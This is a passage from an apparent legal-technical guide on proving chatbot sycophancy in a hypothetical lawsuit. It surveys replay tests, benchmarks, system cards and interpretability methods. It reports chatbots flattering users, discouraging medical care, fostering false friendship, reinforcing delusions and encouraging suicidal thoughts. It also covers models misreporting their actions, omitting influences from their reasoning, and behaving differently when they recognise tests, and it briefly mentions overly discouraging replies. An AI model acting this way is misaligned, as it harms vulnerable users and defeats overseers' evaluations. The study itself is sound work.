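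4. Repeat many times. If a model gives harmful advice 31 percent of the time, five reruns still have a 16 percent chance of showing none.
5. Change one thing and run the same number again.
6. Have people label all the replies without knowing which condition produced them.

What the lawyers change depends on what they want to prove. Substituting a safer version tests whether the company could have avoided the problem, and removing the memory tests whether Robin's stored complaints about the doctor contributed to it.

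The expert could also rewrite Robin's messages so that the user shows no distress. If the bot discourages a cheerful user from consulting a doctor as often as a distressed one, it is just giving bad advice. If it does so mainly when the user is distressed, that looks more like exploiting a weakness, and therefore manipulation. The expert should try several rewrites, because small changes in wording can affect the bot's replies. In *SyPS* (2026), a study of the same social situations worded in different ways, signs of emotional pressure or a wish for validation tended to make models more sycophantic.

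### Robin's 400 reruns

Robin's expert tests how the model responds at the point where Robin asked whether to call the doctor about side effects. The expert compares these responses with those the same model gives under safer instructions that the company had already written but not used.

| System | Replies discouraging Robin from consulting a doctor | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
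| Original | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25% to 38% |
| Safer design | 11 of 200 | 5.5% | 3% to 10% |

The confidence intervals account for chance in the sampling. If the expert repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The gap between the two systems is 25.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 18 to 33, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

This is good evidence of a propensity, because a reply that appears in nearly a third of reruns isn't a fluke. It is also evidence that a safer design was feasible. Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design. In California, a jury can weigh the alternative's feasibility, cost and drawbacks.

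The expert should therefore test for drawbacks too. A bot that answered every question with "ask your doctor" would get a perfect score and be nearly useless. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the company's published account of how it tested the model) reports markedly less sycophancy than in the previous version, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

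If the safer design came out only after Robin's hospitalization, federal rules would generally stop Robin's lawyers from using it to prove a defect. They could still use it to show that the design was feasible if the company disputed that. California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims.

Neither rate shows that the reply changed what Robin did. Robin may have decided a week earlier to stop taking the pills, or may have barely read the message.

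Each rate also covers only one occasion. Suppose Robin raised the subject 20 times, with the same independent odds each time. The original system would discourage Robin about six times on average and the safer one about once, but the safer one would still have a 68 percent chance of doing it at least once. Robin's case is therefore stronger if it rests on repeated discouragement, because the company can argue that a safer bot might well have sent a single decisive message too.

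Labeling mistakes matter less here than they did when a detector searched the whole transcript. Suppose the raters miss 10 percent of the discouraging replies and wrongly label 5 percent of the others, whichever system wrote them. The true rates would then be about 31 percent and 1 percent, and the true gap about 30 points. Mistakes that are equally common for both systems make the measured difference between them smaller, but on average they don't create a difference where there is none.

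### Checking the replay against the log

A replay can go wrong if the rebuilt system differs from the one Robin used. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, for example through delusions. They had various models write new replies at each point, and an AI judge scored the replies for 16 behaviors. About 64 percent of the selected conversations had come from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o behaved much better when they reran it:

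| Share of replies that were | Original conversations | GPT-4o rerun | GPT-5.4 (a newer model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional (such as endorsing a delusion) | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational (such as expressing romantic feelings) | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Moore and colleagues offer two explanations for why the reruns looked milder. They had picked conversations because the original replies were harmful, so an average rerun was bound to look milder. The reruns also lacked parts of the original product, such as its system instructions and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Their judge was also imperfect, matching the majority label of human raters 77.9 percent of the time.

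Both explanations would apply to Robin. Lawyers sue over the worst replies, so reruns at those points will usually produce better replies than the logged ones, even if the expert has rebuilt the system perfectly. The company could then present the lower rate of bad replies in the reruns as proof that the original reply was an aberration.

To separate the two effects, the expert should also rerun a few hundred random replies and compare the logged replies with the reruns on something easy to count. If 12 percent of the logged replies mention doctors but 25 percent of the reruns do, something is missing from the rebuilt system.

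OpenAI has measured how large such errors can be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after its release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

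The researchers' largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behavior was for its habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test system and the real product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

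An error of that size could make Robin's 31 percent badly wrong. The comparison with the safer design is more reliable, because a fault in the rebuilt system would probably affect both rates, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Why four months can't be rerun

Robin's messages in week ten depended on what the bot wrote in week nine. If a safer bot had persuaded Robin to see the doctor in the first week, Robin might never have asked the later questions. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing one reply at a time and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.

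That solution has the safer model reply at the end of a conversation it would probably never have had. Its input includes months of the original bot's criticism of the doctor, and it may continue that criticism. A one-reply test can therefore understate how much the safer design would have helped if it had been used from the start.

Cutting out the history can also skew the result. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. An expert who gives the model only the last 20 messages may therefore measure a lower rate than Robin's bot had.

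The alternative is to have a language model play Robin, so that the user's messages can respond to the new replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tried to imitate particular people this way, building simulated users from their old Reddit posts and having these users talk with three models. Robin's messages would provide plenty of material.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar to one another, and showed little realistic frustration. A simulated Robin might agree to call the doctor at the first suggestion, which would make the safer bot look better than it is. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), detailed user profiles raised the correlation between simulated and real users' ratings of AI assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for math tutoring, but tutoring is much simpler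 than a four-month relationship.

A subtler problem is that the simulated user may change between the conversations being compared. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model playing a user fills in whatever the description leaves out, using cues from the conversation. In their example, a 30-year-old man talks with two health coaches, one more technical than the other. The model may play a serious athlete for the technical coach and a less active man for the other. A difference in the outcome could then come from the change of person rather than the change of coach.

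To catch this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the conversation could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated people differ. Specifying relevant traits in advance reduces the problem. Robin's expert could fix Robin's medical history and earlier attitude to doctors, then check that both sets of simulated Robins still describe that history and attitude the same way.

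With those checks, simulated conversations can show how each design behaves over several weeks with a user who resembles Robin, but not what Robin would have done, because the simulation can't be checked against events that never happened.

### DarkBench and the sycophancy tests

Most published tests of chatbots are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that let researchers compare models. For Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, the subject was "dark patterns," design tricks that influence users against their own intentions. They wrote 660 prompts, partly with AI help, to provoke six kinds of behavior:

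- favoring the company's own products
- fostering a false sense of friendship to keep the user
- sycophancy
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it

Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three AI judges looked for the behavior. On average it appeared in 48 percent of conversations. The rates ranged from 13 percent for sycophancy to 79 percent for changing a text's meaning. GPT-4o averaged 55 percent, with 84 percent for false friendship and 16 percent for sycophancy.

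A lawyer could easily misuse these figures by citing 48 percent as the rate at which chatbots manipulate people. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad behavior, and the 48 percent includes harmful content and distorted summaries, which need not manipulate anyone. Kran and colleagues also tested single prompts without the companies' private system instructions and did not check their rates against real use.

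The leading sycophancy tests measure different things under one name:

- SycophancyEval challenges a model's correct answer with a line such as "Are you sure?" and counts how often the model abandons it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive sycophancy" for switching from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure.
- An older set of questions from Ethan Perez and colleagues counts how often a model repeats the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology.
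- ELEPHANT looks for excessive protection of the user's self-image. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it scores whether a reply validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing without question. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who created ELEPHANT, found that 11 models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking in 48 percent of cases.
- SYCON Bench keeps up the pressure over several turns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes its two measures as how quickly a model changes position and how often it shifts.

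A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so an expert who calls a model "sycophantic" should name the test. ELEPHANT is closest to Robin's experience, since the bot accepted Robin's view of the doctor. SycophancyEval would be more relevant if the bot had first given correct advice and then dropped it when Robin objected. None of these scores measures how often a model misleads real users over months.

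### Tests of delusion and crisis

Another group of tests follows a troubled user through a whole conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which has 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each. AI judges score whether the model confirms a delusion, enables harm or steps in to protect the user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated people in 16-turn conversations, with and without safety instructions for the chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) explains why testing whole conversations matters: every reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone losing touch with reality.

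Spiral-Bench pairs a chatbot with a model playing a suggestible user for 20 turns. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) adapted it to find out whether such tests reflect what users see. Researchers normally reach a model through its API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses an app. The team ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through the app, and had two research assistants grade every reply.

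GPT-4o's score for bad behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app. The app version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app behaved worse. An API test can therefore be unfair to either side. The graders' scores for individual behaviors had a correlation of only 0.41, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

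Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with Spiral-Bench's from August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's API name was the same. If Robin's lawyers paste the old conversation into today's chatbot, they are probably testing a different system from the one that produced it.

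*DelusionEval* uses real conversations, which brings it closer to real use. But they came from only 18 people, many of whom believed that an AI was conscious or that they had made a great discovery. Robin had an ordinary distrust of a doctor, and a model could score well on *DelusionEval* and still give bad advice about medication.

### System cards and tests that models recognize

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system instructions on claude.ai largely addressed them. In September, Anthropic reported mixed safety results for Mythos 5.1 and again found that the instructions on claude.ai helped. These findings could be useful to Robin because they suggest that a company can make a chatbot safer without retraining the model.

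OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some of them from real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

Google tests its models specifically for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four areas of severe risk. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior, causing severe harm. That threshold concerns what a model can do when misused, but Robin needs evidence of what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to manipulate anyone.

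All such results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a danger that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also raises. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It recognized at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of standard tests, and mistook 5.38 percent of the real conversations for tests. The standard tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming rather than sycophancy, but many sycophancy benchmarks also use formulaic questions.

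The June system card for Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy, but also that the model remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. If it was less sycophantic partly because it recognized the tests, some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

Replay tests are harder for a model to recognize. In the OpenAI study, signs that the model recognized a test were about as common in replays as in real conversations. Editing the log can remove this advantage. Moore and colleagues suspect that their anonymizing software made the test recognizable by inserting full names and professional titles into casual chats. Robin's expert should use the original text under a protective order.

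### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an overly flattering GPT-4o update passed the company's tests before OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025.

During training, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes highly rated replies more likely. For this GPT-4o update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

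Before the launch, the standard tests of behavior generally looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off," but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

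A plaintiff who used ChatGPT that week could have been using the old model, the new one, the new one with corrected instructions, or the restored one, so the exact time of each message matters. The update can't explain every allegation about GPT-4o, because Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update came out.

Plaintiffs could use OpenAI's acknowledgment that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that approval ratings can favor agreeable replies. But the company calls its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became. Robin's lawyers would have to request the test results in discovery or replay conversations on both versions of the model.

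### Replay tests in court

A well-run replay test fits the *Daubert* factors better than a psychologist's reading of the transcript. The other side can repeat it, the sampling error is easy to calculate, and comparing the replay with the log gives some idea of the remaining error. There are no agreed standards for replaying a conversation in a lawsuit, so the two sides should write their own before the test.

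Courts already have a rule for experiments that re-create an event, such as crash tests. In California, under *People v. Bonin* (1989), the conditions must be substantially similar to the original ones but need not be identical. Disputes over admissibility will therefore focus on whether the replay left out memories, used the wrong model version or shortened the history. The company might also argue that replay is a new scientific technique that needs general acceptance under *Kelly*. Robin's lawyers could answer that running a product repeatedly and counting failures is ordinary engineering.

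If the rebuilt system passes the comparison with the log, a judge should usually let the jury hear both rates. The expert could testify that the original system was much more likely to discourage Robin from consulting a doctor at that moment. Explaining why the model favored such replies requires examining its internal workings, and finding out whether such replies change people's behavior requires experiments on human users.

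### Benchmarks in court

Benchmarks are weaker evidence about Robin but can be good evidence about the company. If a public test had shown the model's sycophancy before Robin signed up, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known. A published test also shows that the company could have checked for the problem. But an expert who used GPT-4o's 16 percent result on *DarkBench* to conclude what caused Robin's hospitalization would leave the kind of gap between data and conclusion that led to the exclusion of expert testimony in *Joiner*.

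Companies may offer good test scores as proof of safety, and courts have sometimes accepted similar general evidence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that he couldn't examine the software that had rated his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed the rating, partly because earlier studies had found the software reasonably accurate. Cen and colleagues argue that such studies are often a poor substitute for testing a system on the case in dispute, because accuracy can vary with the people and the setting.

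The *Loomis* court required each score to come with written warnings, including one that no one had validated the software on Wisconsin's population. A judge who admits a benchmark score in Robin's case could similarly tell the jury whether anyone has validated the benchmark on conversations that last for months.

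## Looking inside the model and asking it to explain itself

When Robin's expert replayed the question about side effects, the original system discouraged consulting a doctor in 62 of 200 runs. The company could accept that figure but argue that the model had learned bad medical information or was following preferences Robin had saved. Robin's lawyers would argue that training had given the model a tendency to please users, so it repeated what Robin wanted to hear. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might help a court choose between these explanations.

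As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Companies don't normally store activations, but an expert with the full log and the right weights can recalculate them almost exactly by feeding the same text back in, because the only random step is picking each token. This lets the expert examine the reply Robin actually received, whereas a replay produces new replies.

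Neither a chatbot account nor an ordinary API connection gives access to the model's activations, so the company would have to hand over the weights or run the analysis under supervision. Most published research either uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, or comes from the company that made the model.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations instead of its words. Researchers collect examples of, say, honest and deceptive replies, record the activations for each, and find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. The probe then flags any reply that scores above a chosen threshold.

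Probes can sometimes detect differences that barely show in the text. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put a Gemma 2 model in 948 situations with social pressure to agree. They instructed it to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that read only the replies identified the instruction 57.8 percent of the time. Probes on the model's 14th and later layers identified it every time.

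An expert might be able to use such a probe to tell whether Robin's bot agreed in order to win approval. But the probes may have detected only the instructions. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the instructions and varied the kind of pressure instead, and new probes were still 96.7 percent accurate. Even then, the probes could have been detecting the pressure in the user's message rather than the model's reason for giving in.

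A probe can also make many errors despite a high headline score. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would score a random falsified case above a random honest one about 98 percent of the time. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 percent of the falsified cases, and at 1 percent it caught 18.9 percent. If the 2 percent setting worked equally well on single replies, and 100 of Robin's 5,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would produce about 57 correct flags and 98 false ones.

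The deceiving agents in that test were Gemini agents, but the researchers fed their transcripts into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. Probing a substitute model may be a good way to detect falsehoods, but it can't show why Gemini wrote them. An expert who couldn't get the model Robin used might be tempted to probe a substitute too.

Probes also depend heavily on their training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions for generating honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6 percent of the variation in how well deception probes performed. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found that sycophancy test datasets fell into two clusters, and that probes trained on one did poorly on the other. The second study used only small Llama models.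 Still, the other side should ask how many probes Robin's expert tried before choosing one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what researchers have already thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to discover a model's concepts without labels. It converts each activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. *No Matter Who You Are* gives the equations:

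*z* = σ(*h*W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt *h* = *z*W_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b until the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while σ helps keep most entries in *z* at zero. Each entry is called a "feature." Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "flattery."

These labels are a weak point because they describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the feature's effect on the model's replies. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searched a public database of feature labels for "sycophantic" and took the 50 best matches for each model.

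Features have also been disappointing as detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first with sparse autoencoders among the options and then without. Sparse autoencoders were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on new data. They gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse than a plain probe when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, as a four-month conversation would.

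*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that these comparisons depend on how researchers build the simpler methods, and that positive results elsewhere need not contradict them. Features may still reveal a tendency nobody had thought to look for, but once an expert knows what to look for, a plain probe will usually be easier to defend in court.

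### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It works like this:

1. Write a definition of the trait, such as sycophancy.
2. Have the model answer the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it. Discard replies that don't comply.
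3. Average the activations for each set of replies and subtract: *v* = (average with the trait) – (average without it).
4. To monitor a conversation, measure how far each new activation *h* points along *v*. To steer the model, add a multiple of *v* as it writes: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it.

The result depends on how the trait is defined. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "evil" as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" out of malice. Robin's bot could score very low on that trait and still have exploited Robin's loneliness.

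In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to track how a chatbot's character changes during a conversation. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with up to 1,200 replies for each role. They calculated the direction in each model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from the average role. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within a normal range along that direction mitigated the problem.

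An expert could plot the same measure over Robin's four months. But a bot might flatter Robin constantly without ever leaving its usual character, and this measure would miss the flattery.

If an expert adds a steering vector and Robin's bot stops agreeing, that doesn't prove the expert has found the cause of the agreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophancy vector, built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with vectors for three critical roles, including skeptic and judge. Other researchers had built the role vectors without reference to sycophancy, and they pointed in directions almost unrelated to the sycophancy vector's. Yet on average they reduced sycophancy 68 percent as much as the sycophancy vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent as much on Qwen 3 32B. On Qwen, even random vectors of the same strength reduced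 sycophancy on average.

Agreement also isn't always sycophantic. If Robin said the drug had unpleasant side effects, the bot may have agreed because it was true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise differently, which suggests that an expert could separate them. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement while agreement with correct facts stayed above 70 percent. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both kinds of agreement, so an expert who gave a jury the obvious explanation, that the vector lined up only with the sycophantic kind, would have been wrong.

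### Tracing a reply and switching features off

An attribution graph shows how a model's features influence one another as it produces a particular word. Researchers build a substitute that imitates the model using sparse features, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard calculation in a prompt where the user said they had got 4. Claude's written working seemed to confirm that answer, but the graph indicated that Claude had worked backward from the user's 4 to find an intermediate figure that would produce it.

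Robin's lawyers would want evidence like that about the reply on side effects. But the team got satisfying insight from its graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and those prompts were short. A graph also describes the substitute, so researchers have to confirm it with experiments on the real model. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that interpretability is valuable but concedes that it is labor-intensive and doesn't yet scale well to the most advanced models.

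The usual experiment is ablation, in which researchers remove a feature or direction while the model runs and see whether its output changes. Jain and colleagues added and removed the internal pattern for approval-seeking. Adding it to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the change in behavior that the approval-seeking instructions caused. Removing it from an approval-seeking run had less than 7 percent of the effect of wiping out the whole layer, after they allowed for the effect of removing random directions. The model apparently represents the tendency in several overlapping ways, so the others can compensate when one is removed.

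In legal terms, the pattern was enough to produce the behavior but was not a but-for cause, because the behavior continued without the pattern. If the company's expert switched off a sycophancy feature in Robin's bot and got the same reply about the doctor, the expert could claim that sycophancy did not contribute to the reply, but that claim could easily be wrong.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they measure how small changes in an activation affect what the model writes at that point and later, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. They can then list the words that a given activation makes the model most likely to write. In safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared on the lists even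 when the model's output contained no such reasoning. Removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional," which suggested that the model had recognized it was being tested, sometimes led to harmful behavior.

Jurors would probably find it damning if "manipulation" topped the lens's list just before the bot wrote "you know your body better than he does." But the model might have been representing Robin's complaint that the doctor was manipulative. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit into one token. To show that the concept affected the reply, Robin's expert would have to remove the model's representation of it and show that the reply changed.

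Other systems describe activations in full sentences, which look even more like explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers score these descriptions on how well another system can rebuild the activation from them. A description could pass that test without explaining the model's answer.

### The model's written reasoning

If Robin's bot wrote out its reasoning before it answered, that text may look like a direct explanation of its reply. To test whether such reasoning reveals the real cause, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as someone's opinion that the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

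A model's stated reasoning often omits a hint that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested 12 open-weight models in 41,832 runs and found overall acknowledgment rates between 39.7 and 89.9 percent. For hints designed to trigger sycophancy, the rate was 53.9 percent, so the reasoning left out the influence in nearly half of those cases.

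Even these rates are uncertain, because researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was barely better than chance at its lowest (a kappa of 0.06).

Which text the expert reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer mentioned the hint in 32.4 percent of these cases, only the hidden reasoning did in 55.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. If Robin's bot was a reasoning model, the lawyers should therefore demand the full reasoning, not just the summary on Robin's screen.

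A model's stated reasoning may have helped produce its answer even if it omits something else that influenced the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example in which a model was asked whether a sea of mercury could carry a coin along. The model first reasoned that the coin would sink or be unable to move freely, and answered no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it reasoned that the flowing mercury would carry the coin, and answered yes without mentioning the professor.

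In other tests, however, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same, so the written steps can't always have affected it. If the hidden reasoning included the sentence "the user will be upset if I recommend the doctor," that would be useful evidence for Robin, especially if deleting the sentence changed the reply. The absence of any mention of Robin's feelings would be only weak evidence for the company.

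### Asking the model why it said something

Robin's lawyers might ask the bot why it discouraged Robin from seeing the doctor. If they paste the conversation into a different model, that model can only interpret the text as any other reader would. The original model's answer could in principle draw on its internal states, but it could also be a plausible invention. In the 2025 Anthropic study, Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done so, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one.

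In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can ever report their internal states accurately. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and injected it into a model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that they may make up the further details they give.

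Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such experiments detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. In these trials, four open-weight models often reported that their activations had been tampered with, even after being instructed to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence.

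Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept shifted models' reports by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection. But for a model, noticing an injected concept is very different from explaining why it gave bad medical advice.

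Some accurate reports are also not based on the signal they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training can teach a model to report on an internal signal by using clues that merely correlate with it. Training on artificially altered signals made the reports more accurate. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering changed models' numerical ratings of their own states, but a rating was often more closely related to some other state than to the one in the question. If a bot rates its own "desire to please" at 8 out of 10, the rating is therefore weak evidence for Robin's lawyers.

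### When a model's account of itself counts as evidence

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes three conditions for accepting a model's statement about its inner states as evidence:

- The answer stays the same when the questioner rewords the question or adds a contrary assumption.
- The word "I" refers to the system that is answering, under all those wordings.
- Either no stage of training installed that kind of answer as the default, or the answer demonstrably depends on an internal state. To show the latter, researchers must identify the state independently of the answer, alter it while keeping the prompt fixed, and see the answer change.

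These conditions come from philosophy and don't bind any court. Šekrst developed them for claims about consciousness and tested only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. In response to a plain question, 23 of 25 replies from one of these models were denials that it was conscious. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 replies were claims that it was conscious. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to the model's original training text, but 2,664 times per billion in the sample dialogues from its later training.

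Suppose Robin's bot now writes, "I was trying to keep you talking." A sycophantic model may confess simply because the question sounds like an accusation, so the expert should also ask it neutrally, and in a way that suggests the bot did nothing wrong. The expert would then need to identify an internal state for seeking engagement, using conversations in which nobody asks the model about itself. Comparing confessions with denials wouldn't work, because the resulting vector might represent only the tendency to confess. The expert would then suppress the engagement-seeking state, ask the same question again and see whether the bot still confessed.

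The same conditions apply to a denial. If the bot writes that it would never manipulate anyone, the company can't use this as evidence either, because it may have trained the bot to say so.

### The reliability factors

All these methods can be tested, which is the first thing a court would ask about under *Daubert*. So far, researchers have mostly tested them on planted examples, where they know the right answer because they created the behavior. Nobody has an independent record of why a chatbot gave a real user bad advice. Singh and Devi argue that many AI forensic tools can fail *Daubert* without thorough independent validation, and the same argument applies to these methods.

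Courts don't always insist on independent testing. Cen and colleagues describe *State v. Simmer*, in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found the DNA program TrueAllele generally reliable without requiring such testing of its source code. A company might cite that ruling to defend its unpublished analysis of a model that Robin's experts aren't allowed to examine.

A probe's error rate depends on the threshold, the training examples and the model. The rate at which written reasoning omits a hint also varies widely. A statement such as "this graph explains why the bot discouraged Robin" has no error rate.

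Experts have no agreed standards for which layer to examine, how to define a trait, where to set a threshold or how strongly to steer. As with a replay test, the two sides should agree on these choices in advance, and the expert should report every probe and vector tried, including those that failed.

Many researchers use these techniques but disagree about what the results mean. Much of the work appears first as preprints or on company websites. With its paper on the Jacobian lens, Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired much of that research. Inviting criticism is better than avoiding it, but Anthropic chose the commentators. In California, it would be hard to show that a method introduced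 in July 2026 is generally accepted, as *Kelly* requires.

The evidence must also apply to the bot in the case. A sycophancy vector from Qwen is not evidence about Robin's bot until someone tests it on the right version of that bot, in conversations of similar length.

### What the evidence could help to prove

Robin could use interpretability to support a claim of defective design. The replay test already shows that the original system discouraged Robin more often than the safer one, and jurors can understand those two rates without understanding the model's internals. But the replay can't show whether the model lacked the right medical information or had it and agreed with Robin anyway. Kelkar and colleagues cite research in which models often encoded the correct answer internally but went along with the user. If Robin's expert found that pattern for the disputed reply, it would suggest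 sycophancy rather than a lack of information.

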